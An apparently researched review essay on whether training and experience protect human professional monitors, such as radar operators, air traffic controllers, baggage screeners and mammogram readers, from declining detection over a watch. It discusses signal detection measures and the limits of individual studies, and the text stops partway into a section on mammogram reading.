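# Does expertise protect professional monitors from the vigilance decrement?

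## What is the vigilance decrement, and what would protection from it look like?

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detections, or a slowing of responses, as someone spends longer watching for rare events. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, mostly by asking volunteers to watch a dull display for an hour or two and report an occasional small change. Their interest comes from real jobs such as air traffic control, baggage screening, reading mammograms, watching security cameras or a swimming pool, and flying an aircraft on autopilot. A professional monitor is someone whose job is to watch a scene, display or automated system for infrequent events that need action.

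A person can be good at a watching task without staying good at it as time passes. Professional monitors have training, often years of practice, and usually some reason to care about a miss, so it is natural to expect their performance to decline less than that of a student in a laboratory. But a radiologist who finds twice as many tumours as a trainee at nine in the morning might still have the same percentage drop in detections by noon.

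### Wartime radar and the Clock Test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their scopes for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that they missed more blips as the watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. Psychologists therefore first encountered the vigilance decrement as a problem among trained people. This is evidence that training does not give full immunity, but it does not show how fast untrained observers would have declined on the same flights.

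In 1943 the Royal Air Force brought in the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its operators were missing submarines and how long a radar shift should last (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Mackworth built a simplified version of the job, the Clock Test, and ran it on British military personnel. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches, and the participant had to press a key. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, which is one step in a hundred. This is the prevalence, the share of inspected items or moments that contain a target.

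Over the full two-hour session, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. Other participants worked for one hour, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Shalev reports that the break restored performance completely.

Two further variations bear on the arguments about causes. In one, participants watched the clock while also waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after the single call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth's team had told participants to be on high alert then and to expect more signals. This made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, treats the phone call as a helpful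 interruption, whereas Shalev calls it a motivating message. The experiment cannot separate the two readings, because the call both interrupted the task and encouraged the participants.

Later work broadly confirmed the shape of the curve and suggested that the decline was modest. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes. Some studies found much larger falls, especially those in which the eye had to follow a continuously sweeping clock hand, and about as many found smaller ones. People's initial detection level was the best predictor of their detection at any moment.

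That last result needs some care because hardly any of the studies had measured a proper starting level, so Teichner used the best score in the first 30 minutes instead. Picking the best of several noisy early scores will produce some apparent decline afterwards even where none exists. He also complained that most experimenters gave their subjects a few minutes of practice and then tested them once or twice. The standard laboratory curve therefore describes beginners, and it is not enough on its own to draw conclusions about professionals.

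The vigilance decrement is defined by slower reactions over a watch as well as fewer detections. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 1958 experiment in which people detected fewer signals on a clock display over time and also responded more slowly to separate light flashes. Short interruptions every five minutes reduced both effects. A slow response may not matter when someone is watching a chart recorder, but it can amount to a miss at motorway speed.

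### Why detections fall

There is no agreed explanation. The three main candidates are worth keeping apart because each gives skill a different job to do.

According to the resource account, every look at the display draws on a limited capacity for effortful attention. The watch offers no chance to restore that capacity, so detection drops as it runs down. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, had 64 students play factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Images of parts flashed up 20 times a minute, and one in twenty was faulty. Detections fell over the watch. The students placed the task near the top of a standard workload scale, far above a card-sorting exercise that other students did, and they finished more distressed and worried than the card-sorters. The old view of vigilance as restful boredom is therefore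 wrong for displays like this one. However, the ratings measure strain, and the depletion of a resource is only inferred from them. If the account is right, expertise should help to the extent that practice makes each look less effortful.

Underload theories, by contrast, attribute the decrement to a job that gives the mind too little to do. Arousal falls or thoughts drift, and the observer keeps responding with little attention. Robertson and colleagues argued in 1997 that repetitive watching becomes "mindless", and they designed a task to make it more so, in which people press a key for every ordinary item and hold back for the rare target. Grier and colleagues gave this version to half of the students in an inspection experiment. If mindlessness meant withdrawing effort, these students should have reported less workload and stress than the others. Their ratings were almost identical, and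 their detections fell less steeply, which the theory does not easily explain. But the task demanded a judgement every three seconds, so the ratings don't extend to an hour of watching empty road, which demands none. If underload theories are right, expertise could even make the decrement worse, because a task that has become easy leaves more room for the mind to wander.

Another possible explanation is that people save effort more or less on purpose, because looking hard so rarely turns anything up. *The vigilance decrement* quotes a 1963 passage in which Jerison and Pickett suggested this, writing of "the observer's decisions about whether or not to attend to the display". Scerbo and colleagues found some evidence for it when they made the intervals between items irregular. People could no longer tell when it was safe to look away and rest, and performance got worse. The resource account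 can also explain this result, since rests between regularly spaced items would let capacity recover. Mackworth's telephone call is harder for a pure resource account to explain, because one message should not restore depleted capacity. His danger zone is hard for the effort-saving account to explain, because it gave people an excellent reason to look harder and they detected no more. On this view, thousands of uneventful hours have taught experts that close attention is usually wasted.

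More than one theory of the vigilance decrement can be right. Broadbent, the British psychologist whose work on attention shaped much of this field, concluded in 1971 that no single theory would explain all the findings, and later evidence has not contradicted him.

### What a drop in detections can mean

A monitor may report fewer targets at the end of a watch than at the start because she has become worse at telling targets from harmless events, or because she now wants more evidence before reporting a target. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the early 1960s, distinguishes these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the monitor reports. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events that she reports as targets.

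The theory supposes that every event produces some quantity of evidence in the observer's mind. Targets produce more on average, but both kinds of event vary, so their distributions form two overlapping bell curves. The observer says "target" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the point midway between them. On the usual assumption that the curves are normal and equally wide, both follow from the two rates:

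d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, and a positive criterion means the observer requires more evidence before reporting a target.

In the invented example below, hits always fall from 90% to 80%. Only the false alarms differ.

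| Point in the watch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| End: stricter criterion | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| End: lower sensitivity | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| End: looking away one-ninth of the time | 80% | 8.9% | 2.19 | 0.25 |

If false alarms fall to 4%, d′ stays near 2.6. The observer can tell targets from non-targets as well as before but is more reluctant to report a target. If false alarms stay at 10%, d′ drops from 2.56 to 2.12, which means the observer has become worse at telling them apart. The value of c also rises in this second case, even though the observer's cutoff hasn't moved, because c is measured from the midpoint between the target and non-target curves. The target curve has shifted toward the non-target curve, which moves the midpoint and leaves the cutoff on the strict side of it.

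The observer in the bottom row is as sharp and as willing to report a signal as at the start whenever she looks, but for one-ninth of the time she isn't looking and produces neither hits nor false alarms. The formulas therefore give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed. *The vigilance decrement* raises this problem against much of the literature, because lapses of attention are very hard to distinguish from changes in sensitivity and criterion.

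Researchers have argued for sixty years over which of these changes produces the decrement. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments in 1977 and found that the criterion consistently grew stricter with time. Sensitivity rarely fell, and where it did, the loss was about 20%. That same year, Parasuraman and Davies traced the loss to tasks that presented stimuli quickly and required comparing them with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. The 2025 history gives reasons to doubt that this settled the question, including lapses like the one in the table and the scarcity of false alarms in vigilance studies.

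The scarcity of false alarms matters because the z function is steep at the extremes. With hits at 80%, d′ is about 3.2 at a false alarm rate of 1% and about 3.9 at 0.1%. In a short session, that difference in rate might be one or two stray key presses. Teichner thought the problem serious enough to leave these measures out of his analysis, so he could not say what his 10-point loss consisted of.

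Part of the criterion shift may be sensible learning. The practice period in an experiment often contains many targets and the real watch contains few, so volunteers gradually learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and they give it more often. A professional monitor with ten years on the job already knows this when the watch begins. Her criterion could be strict from the first minute and stay that way, and her detection rate would then hold steady through the watch even if she were no more attentive than the volunteers.

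### Four things that expertise could do

"Experience protects against the decrement" can mean four things. Expertise might raise the starting level, so that a professional detects more at every point but declines as much as anyone else. It might delay the decline, or slow it once it begins. Or it might improve only what the person does after noticing something. The next table gives invented hit rates for a newcomer, whose rate falls ten points in half an hour, and for four experts who each have one of these advantages.

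| Observer | Start | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 80% | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Expert, higher starting level | 90% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| Expert, later onset | 80% | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| Expert, flatter decline | 80% | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| Expert, better response | 80% | 74% | 70% | 70% |

An employer would want to treat these people differently. The expert with the higher starting level detects more than anyone else in the table at every moment, but she needs breaks as much as the newcomer does. A later onset justifies a somewhat longer first stint but gives no advantage by the end of the hour. Only the flatter decline is a reason to trust someone with a long unbroken watch. The expert with the better response looks the same as the newcomer in any study that counts only detections, even if he would do much better in an emergency.

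Real data are seldom this clear, and there are several ways to mistake one advantage for another. The most common is probably the ceiling effect. Suppose two observers' sensitivity falls by the same amount, 0.44 on the d′ scale, while their false alarms stay at 10%. An observer who starts with 80% hits drops to about 66%, while one who starts at 99% drops only to 97%. The hit rates would suggest that the second observer hardly declined, because he started higher and the task was too easy to expose his loss. Harder targets would show the loss, as would a measure such as d′ if there were enough false alarms to calculate it.

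A floor effect has the opposite result, because people who detect very little at the outset have little room to decline. In Teichner's pooled data, the group with the lowest initial detection rate, between 30% and 39%, showed no decline. If researchers compared such observers with skilled ones, they would find that the skilled ones declined faster, and might conclude that expertise makes vigilance worse.

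Scoring performance over long periods can make a later onset of decline look like a better starting level. Many experimenters report one score for each 20 or 30 minutes, which is as long as most of the decline takes. If professionals begin to decline after 15 minutes and novices decline at once, the professionals' first score will be higher even if both groups started at the same level.

Professionals may also differ from newcomers because of who enters and stays in the job. People who cannot stand monotonous watching tend to leave, and employers may screen them out beforehand. Those who remain may always have lost vigilance slowly during a task, so comparing them with newcomers could show a real difference that experience did not cause. This matters for training programmes, since more years of work will not give a new recruit the temperament of those who stayed. Testing the same people before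 and after they gain experience avoids this problem, but requires a very long study.

Many studies of professionals include no novices, usually because novices aren't allowed to screen real luggage or control real aircraft. If the professionals' performance declines, this shows that they aren't immune, but not whether novices would have declined faster. If it holds steady, the task may simply be one on which nobody would decline. The studies of wartime radar patrols have this limitation, as do most later field studies of radar staff.

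### From noticing to preventing a crash

When the monitor has to act as well as report, detection is only part of what matters. For a hazard that a person could in principle avert, the chance of success is a product of three terms:

chance of preventing a crash = chance of attending when the hazard appears × chance of recognising it in time if attending × chance of an adequate response if recognised

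Each term is conditional on the one before it, so multiplying them does not require the three to be independent. The terms also separate failures that a laboratory hit rate combines. On the Clock Test, a participant who had looked away and one who was looking but failed to see the jump would both be scored as missing it.

Because the chance of preventing a crash is the product of the chances of attending, recognizing the problem and responding correctly, skill at the last two steps can only partly make up for lost attention. In an example with invented figures, a newcomer has a 95% chance of attending at the start of a watch and a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the other two steps, so he prevents about 77% of crashes. An experienced colleague who attends just as much but has a 98% chance at each of the other steps prevents about 91%. If the chance of attending falls to 70% for both after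 an uneventful hour, the newcomer prevents about 57% and his colleague about 67%. She still prevents more crashes than he does, but fewer than he did at the start of the watch. Even with perfect recognition and responses, she would prevent only 70%.

If expertise also keeps people attentive, the limit rises with expertise. Whether it has this effect is uncertain, and that is the most important question for a fallback test driver. A fallback test driver is a trained person who sits in a test vehicle, supervises its automated driving system and must intervene when the system fails.

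## Do trained radar operators and air traffic controllers decline over a watch?

The wartime evidence on radar operators is limited. Royal Air Force researchers reported in 1944 that detection dropped after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the 1944 report was brief, gave few details of the method and didn't say how many operators were studied.

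Later studies are more informative, but several don't separate time on task, sleep loss and hour of day, which change together during a shift. Time on task is the time since a watch began or since the last break, and the vigilance decrement is the decline in performance as that time increases. Sleep loss builds up with hours awake and with short nights earlier in the week. The hour of day has its own effect, because the body clock makes people sleepiest in the small hours even if they have slept. A radar operator who reacts slowly at five in the morning, 50 minutes after her last break, may be slow for any of these reasons. A break helps with time on task, but addressing sleep loss and the hour of day requires a different roster.

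### Test aircraft in a live air picture

The most realistic study of radar watching took place at North Bay, Ontario, where NORAD, the joint Canadian and US aerospace defence organisation, identifies every aircraft that enters Canadian airspace. Operators first have to spot each aircraft on a console, either from its radar return or from its transponder, a device that answers radar with the aircraft's identity. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau, 1995) measured how long this took them.

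According to See, Pigeau's team added simulated tracks that looked exactly like real ones to the live air picture while operators did their actual job. The researchers knew when each simulated aircraft appeared, so they could time how long an operator took to notice it, which is hard to do with real traffic.

Pigeau reported that the delays varied with the geographic area an operator was covering. The midnight shift was particularly prone to a vigilance decrement, though the decrement was weaker than those in laboratory studies. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues say the same study found no decrement in its 16 radar operators. See's account probably explains the disagreement. She writes that time on task had no overall effect on performance, but that operators on the midnight shift, which ran from midnight to 7 a.m., did show a decrement.

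Neither half of this result is very firm. A modest slowing can easily go undetected in an average over 16 people, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't show that operators on the other shifts held steady. The midnight decrement could be partly sleepiness. Between midnight and seven, an operator has been awake for longer and longer, and she passes through the hours when the body clock makes people least alert. She might well slow down even if she never watched for more than 20 minutes at a stretch. See calls the result "entirely consistent" with laboratory research, which seems too strong, since volunteers in laboratories show the decrement without working through the night.

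Some evidence suggests that the length of a stint still matters at night. A graph in SKYbrary's *Attention and Vigilance (OGHFA BN)* (2022), an aviation briefing note, shows that air traffic controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 of rest than when they alternated 60 with 60, especially at night. Both schedules have the same share of rest, so total working time cannot explain the difference. This would mean that sleepy operators decline faster within each stint. But the note gives no source for the graph, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

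Rosters can make night shifts worse regardless of what happens at the console. By 2019, the crews at North Bay were working two 12-hour days followed by two 12-hour nights (Riendeau, 2019, *Waking up with a fresh perspective*).

Experience may explain why the decrement was weaker than in the laboratory, but the job also differed from the Clock Test in ways that would help anyone. A double jump of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second, so a participant who looked away missed it for good. An aircraft track persists, so an operator who looks away for a few seconds will usually detect it only a few seconds late. The operators also had real responsibility for the airspace, unlike laboratory volunteers. The study included no novices, so it can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of the job.

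### Controllers and students on the same task

An experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included untrained people as well as controllers. The agency expected automation to turn air traffic controllers from active planners into monitors, and its researchers wanted to know how well they would cope. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested 16 controllers who taught at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City. They were about 37 years old on average and had more than ten years of field experience.

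Each controller spent two hours at a console that resembled a radar unit. The screen always held 16 aircraft, each with a small block of letters and numbers giving its identity, altitude and speed. A rotating line updated the screen every six seconds. Ten times in each half-hour, one aircraft's altitude jumped above 55,000 feet or below 15,000 feet, and the controller had to press a button as soon as he noticed. If he didn't notice, the altitude went back to normal after a minute.

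Half of the controllers then corrected the altitude themselves with a light pen. To encourage complacency, the experimenters told the other half that a computer would normally correct it and that they should act only if it failed, which it never did. This second group's detection times appeared somewhat longer, but the difference was well within chance. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the ordinary version may already have been as passive as a task can get, or that training and experience kept the controllers attentive in the backup role. They could not tell which because they had not tested untrained people in that role.

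Controllers in both versions took longer to spot the changes towards the end of the session. Thackray and Touchstone compared them with 16 college students, aged 18 to 29, drawn at random from a larger group who had done the light-pen version in an earlier study. The controllers were faster than the students throughout the two hours and missed fewer signals. Fourteen controllers caught every signal and the other two missed one each, a total of two misses in 640 signals. Eight students caught every signal, three missed one, and five missed between two and four, a total of between 13 and 23 misses in 640.

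But detection times rose for both controllers and students in the last half-hour, and the two curves were roughly parallel. The interaction between group and period, which tests whether the curves differ in shape, had an F value below 1, so the shapes differed no more than random variation between people would produce. The controllers performed better at the start, but there was no sign that their decline began later or was more gradual.

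The experiment found no sign of a difference, but its groups were too small to rule one out. With 16 people in each group, a simple comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in slowing of one standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals), but only about a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. The result therefore makes a large protective effect of experience unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. It is also possible that the controllers declined more, because they started with shorter detection times and an equal rise in seconds is a larger percentage rise for them.

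The groups were not well matched either. The controllers were about 15 years older than the students. They had also just heard a recording explaining that the experiment concerned the future of controllers' work, which probably gave them more reason to try hard. Afterwards they rated themselves as more attentive than the students rated themselves, though they also found the task "very monotonous" and the students found it only moderately so. Some of the controllers' advantage in speed may therefore come from pride, but their detection times still did not stay level for the full two hours.

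The slowing came much later than on the Clock Test. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that people could sustain attention evenly on their task for about 90 minutes. They called the increase, measured in seconds, unimpressive, but worried that it reflected falling alertness. They thought this might slow a controller's reaction to a real emergency by much more than it slowed a button press, though they had not tested this.

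### The same console with fewer aircraft

Five years earlier, the same laboratory had tested 48 male university students in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977). Each student watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. They took an average of 2.5 seconds to notice a signal with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the students watching 16 aircraft became slower as the session went on.

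The rise came mostly from a few very slow detections. Each student's longest delay in a half-hour averaged 17 seconds at the start and 23 seconds at the end, while the shortest delays did not change reliably. The students could evidently still spot a signal quickly late in the session, but they lapsed more often. Electrodes near the eye showed that some of them had at least partly closed their eyes while a signal was still undetected, but these closures averaged only 2.4 seconds, too short to explain delays of 20 seconds. Half of the students came in the morning and half in the afternoon, so the decline with time on task was not due to night work.

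The two experiments used nearly the same apparatus, and their main features compare as follows.

| | Thackray and colleagues, 1977 | Thackray and Touchstone, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 students | 16 controllers, 16 students |
| Aircraft on screen | 4, 8 or 16 | 16 |
| Signal | Altitude reads 999 | Altitude above 550 or below 150, in hundreds of feet |
| Signals per half-hour | 10 | 10 |
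| Practice | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Who slowed | Only the 16-aircraft group | Both groups |

The 1977 students still can't be compared directly with the 1982 controllers, because their tasks differed. The students looked for a reading of 999, which stands out, while the controllers had to read an altitude such as 560 and compare it with a limit held in memory. The 48 students in 1977 together missed one of 1,920 signals, while the 16 students who later did the controllers' task missed at least 13 of 640. Despite its flaws, the later group is the better comparison.

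In the 1977 experiment, untrained students watched 4 or 8 aircraft for two hours without slowing, so steady performance by experienced controllers on those displays would not show that expertise protects them. The same caution applies to NORAD operators, whose detection times varied with the area they were covering.

It is unclear why 16 aircraft should cause a decline and 8 should not. Thackray and colleagues leaned towards Jerison and Pickett's idea that people stop looking hard when they seldom find anything. The number of signals was the same in every condition, so a glance at any one aircraft was less likely to reveal a signal when there were 16. The idea also fits a 1966 finding by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein that the decline on a crowded display disappeared when signals came more than twice as often. But Thackray and colleagues could not explain a 1961 study by Adams and colleagues,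 which compared displays of 6 and 36 symbols with the same number of signals and found that detection slowed by only about one second over three hours on both.

The evidence on sonar, in which operators search for submarines by sound, is also divided. E. Elliott wrote in 1960 that the classic steep decline never appeared in close simulations of radar or asdic, as the British then called sonar. He said performance sometimes fell slowly over a two-hour watch but more often did not fall at all. Colquhoun, however, reported declines in sonar monitoring in work published between 1967 and 1977. Even if Elliott was right that realistic tasks produce different results from artificial ones, that does not show that trained sonar operators sustain their performance better than other people would on the same realistic task.

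### Tired controllers at the end of a shift

Some recent research on controllers has measured fatigue over a whole shift, which is easily mistaken for the vigilance decrement. Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, gave 17 licensed controllers a three-minute test in which a visual signal appeared every three seconds and they had to press a button. The controllers took the test up to an hour before a shift, during a scheduled break, and up to an hour after the shift. They completed 471 usable sessions across different rosters.

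The controllers reacted more slowly after a shift than before it and had more lapses (responses that took over half a second). Their reactions during the break were no slower than before work. Misses (responses that took over a second) stayed rare throughout. The controllers felt much sleepier on evening and night shifts, but their average reaction times did not differ reliably between those shifts and daytime ones. This is weaker evidence against a time-of-day effect than it appears, because the daytime category included shifts that began at about four in the morning. The controllers' fastest responses did slow by the end of evening and night shifts.

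The controllers' slowing across a shift reflects some combination of hours worked, hours awake and time of day. Drogoul and colleagues describe it as an effect of time on task, but it isn't one in the sense used here, because the controllers had breaks during the shift and took the test away from their radar screens. The three-minute test was also too short to show much of a decrement during the test itself.

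The comparison group doesn't show whether expertise protects against the decrement either. The group was 36 healthy adults, with an average age of 23, who had been awake for 20 hours in a laboratory. The controllers reacted more slowly than this group in every condition, even before starting work. Drogoul and colleagues attribute this to chronic fatigue from disrupted sleep, which may be part of the reason, but age and equipment could also have added to the controllers' reaction times. The controllers were almost 20 years older on average and took the test at ordinary workstations.

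Ships' officers show a similar slowing over a much longer unbroken duty. In an eight-day study by Van Leeuwen and colleagues, described by See, 30 bridge officers worked four hours on and eight hours off in a realistic simulator, with a short vigilance test at the start and end of each watch. They were slower and had more lapses at the end of every watch, whatever the time of day, so working in the small hours can't be the whole explanation. The study can't separate the effect of four hours of watching from that of four extra hours awake, but the officers' training had clearly not made them immune to the combination.

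### Experience of controlling and experience of watching

The evidence on the rate of decline comes almost entirely from the 1982 experiment, the only one of these studies that put trained and untrained people through the same watch. Both groups slowed at about the same rate. Later work on controllers adds little to this comparison. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of professional controllers during 45-minute simulations based on traffic at Munich airport, one of which was mostly automated. Patterns they had first identified in students also tracked changes in the controllers' vigilance, with an accuracy of up to 84%. This suggests that a loss of vigilance looks much the same in both groups. However, the students had done a simple reaction test, so the study cannot show which group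 would lose vigilance sooner.

Research on underloaded controllers is scarce, partly because controllers have traditionally had too much work rather than too little. According to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), V. D. Hopkin, a specialist in the psychology of air traffic control, suggested in 1995 that the large body of work on overload had led to a relative neglect of underload.

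The controllers in the 1982 experiment had years of practice at reading a radar screen, which may be why they were faster. They had much less practice at watching one with almost nothing to do, because their job is to predict conflicts, give instructions and check that pilots follow them. Their knowledge of traffic was little use, because the altitude changes were random and far larger than normal. The NORAD operators, who did have experience of surveillance, showed the weak decrement. Years of surveillance may protect people in a way that years of controlling traffic do not. Testing this would require recruits and experienced operators to watch the same crowded display for at least two hours, in daytime and after a normal night's sleep.

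## Do baggage screeners and mammogram readers miss more as a session goes on?

Airport baggage screeners and radiologists who read mammograms search one still image after another for something that is rarely there. Each image stays in view while they search it, unlike the pointer movements on Mackworth's clock. Airports and hospitals log the screeners' and radiologists' decisions, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of real cases, far more than any study of radar operators has covered.

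### Four hours of X-ray images

The longest test of baggage screeners took place in a laboratory. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed the results of 66 certified screeners, who looked at simulated X-ray images of carry-on bags without a break for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. Some bags contained a gun, a knife, a homemade bomb or an opaque object, and the screeners had to say whether each bag contained a threat.

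Screeners found fewer threats in the third and fourth hours than in the first. They also raised fewer false alarms, and that drop was already clear by the second hour. Their sensitivity, which Ghylin and colleagues measured with A′ (an alternative to d′ that does not assume bell-shaped curves), did not change reliably. Their criterion seems to have become stricter. For security reasons, the researchers multiplied the published rates by an undisclosed constant, so the size of the drop is unknown.

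The screeners also answered faster, whether they were right or wrong. Ghylin and colleagues used a statistical model to split the time on each image into searching and everything else, such as judging a suspicious object after finding it. When screeners correctly reported a threat, their search time shrank over the four hours but the rest of their time did not. It seems more likely that they were cutting their searches short than getting used to the images, because familiarity should have made them quicker at judging objects too.

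A shorter search, like a lapse of attention, can look like a stricter criterion, because someone who stops sooner also finds fewer harmless objects that resemble threats. Ghylin and colleagues think the screeners both searched for less time and became stricter. Either change would fit the effort-saving account.

The experiment shows that certified screeners are not immune to the vigilance decrement, but it is weak evidence about normal working sessions. The screeners worked for four hours without a break, far longer than European airports allow. The results were also grouped into one-hour blocks, which are too long to reveal a decline within the first half-hour.

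### Fictional threats in real luggage

Real bombs and guns hardly ever turn up in hand luggage, so airports can't judge their screeners by real finds. Many instead use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the images of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system shows at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. The system also alerts her when she has missed a fictional threat. This gives the airport a hit rate for each screener during ordinary work, and it makes targets less rare.

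Screeners who detect a higher share of projected fictional threats are also more likely to detect real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using 1.2 million projections and nearly 1,200 covert tests at a European airport. In the covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. The researchers needed about 100 projections to get a reasonably reliable score for one screener.

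The method has two weaknesses for studying the vigilance decrement. These systems usually don't record how many harmless bags a screener wrongly reports, so researchers cannot calculate d′ or the criterion. And in an earlier survey at one airport, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. An obviously fake knife might be easy to spot even for someone barely paying attention, which would hide a decline.

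### Longer sessions at the airport

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a 10-minute break or moves to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit doesn't come from research on baggage screening. An airport security expert told them that it probably came from vigilance experiments. Longer sessions would be easier to staff, so airports have a practical reason to find out whether the limit is needed.

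In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez tracked how well airport screeners detected projected threats over sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate did not change reliably overall. But when screeners handled more than the median of 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so misses roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. This seven-point fall is not far short of the ten-point average that Teichner found in laboratory studies, even though these screeners were trained and doing their real job.

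Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at another airport. They randomly assigned screeners either to work for up to 60 minutes at a time or to continue with the usual 20. They analysed the screeners who had completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the long-session group and 19 in the short-session group. The long-session group had been in the job for 3.7 years on average, and the short-session group for 2.8. The two groups inspected 436,512 images in total, in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

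In the long-session group, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were handling many images. The coefficient for this combined effect of time and load is −0.140, which corresponds to the odds ratio of 0.869 in the article's table. The article's text omits the minus sign and gives 0.140, which would mean the opposite. With the sign corrected, the published coefficients imply these hit rates for a typical screener around midday.

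| Images per minute | Earlier in the session | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

"Earlier" and "later" here mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average load. At an average load, the best estimate is that hits fell by nearly two points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three and a half points to a slight rise. Buser and colleagues' conclusion that hits held steady is therefore less secure than it sounds. High loads accounted for only about 15% of images at this airport.

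The long-session group's average hit rate was 85.5%, and the other group's was 85.7%. This is weak evidence that long sessions do no harm, because individual screeners varied so much that, with groups of this size, the study could have missed a real difference of about four points. The long sessions also averaged only 35 minutes, because screeners often stopped before the hour was up.

The instructions allowed screeners to finish early if they felt tired or were losing concentration. In 129 of 1,170 sessions, screeners recorded stopping for one of these reasons or for another reason of their own. The results from late in a session therefore come disproportionately from people who felt able to carry on. Screeners who answered a survey afterwards said that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes on average.

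The researchers also did not control the load. Busy periods may bring different passengers with different bags. The researchers calculated load from the number of images each screener processed, so a screener who hurried through a queue would have raised her own load and probably missed more. But the arrival of bags must have determined much of the pace. The long-session group processed about seven images a minute and took 3.6 seconds to decide on each, so they spent less than half of each minute examining bags. During quiet periods they had even more time to rest between images.

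At every load, screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's 2020 explanation that people protect their mental resources by spending less time on each search, which is close to Jerison and Pickett's idea of saving effort. The trial counts against a simple underload theory, which predicts the steepest decline when there are few images to inspect. It is weaker evidence against the resource account. Buser and colleagues argue that running out of resources should not make people faster, but someone who is running out might well give up sooner.

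Three of the same researchers found a similar result in a simulation published in 2020. Professional screeners worked for 60 minutes, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Their hit rate stayed the same, but they kept getting faster and raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

With enough data, a small decline appears even in ordinary sessions. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 projected threats shown to 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years. The screeners worked sometimes beside the X-ray machines, where the noise averaged about 65 decibels, and sometimes in a remote room, where it averaged about 32. The analysis excluded sessions longer than 25 minutes.

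The hit rate fell with time in both places, and it fell faster at higher loads. But the drop was tiny, as the published coefficients imply a fall of about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time on task. Working in the remote room raised the hit rate by 1.1 points but did not detectably change how fast it fell. As time passed, screeners also spent less time on images in which they missed a threat, while the time they took to find one hardly changed. This again suggests that they were giving up their searches earlier.

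### Mammograms in England and Norway

Mammogram readers often work for much longer than 20 minutes. European guidelines in 2006 stated that their performance deteriorated after 30 to 40 minutes, but this claim rested mainly on expert opinion. Two very large studies have since tested it.

In England, two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used records from a trial at 46 screening centres, covering 360 readers and 1,069,566 women. Readers had to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year to qualify. The screening software recorded the time of each decision, so the researchers could count how many cases each reader had examined since their last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision.

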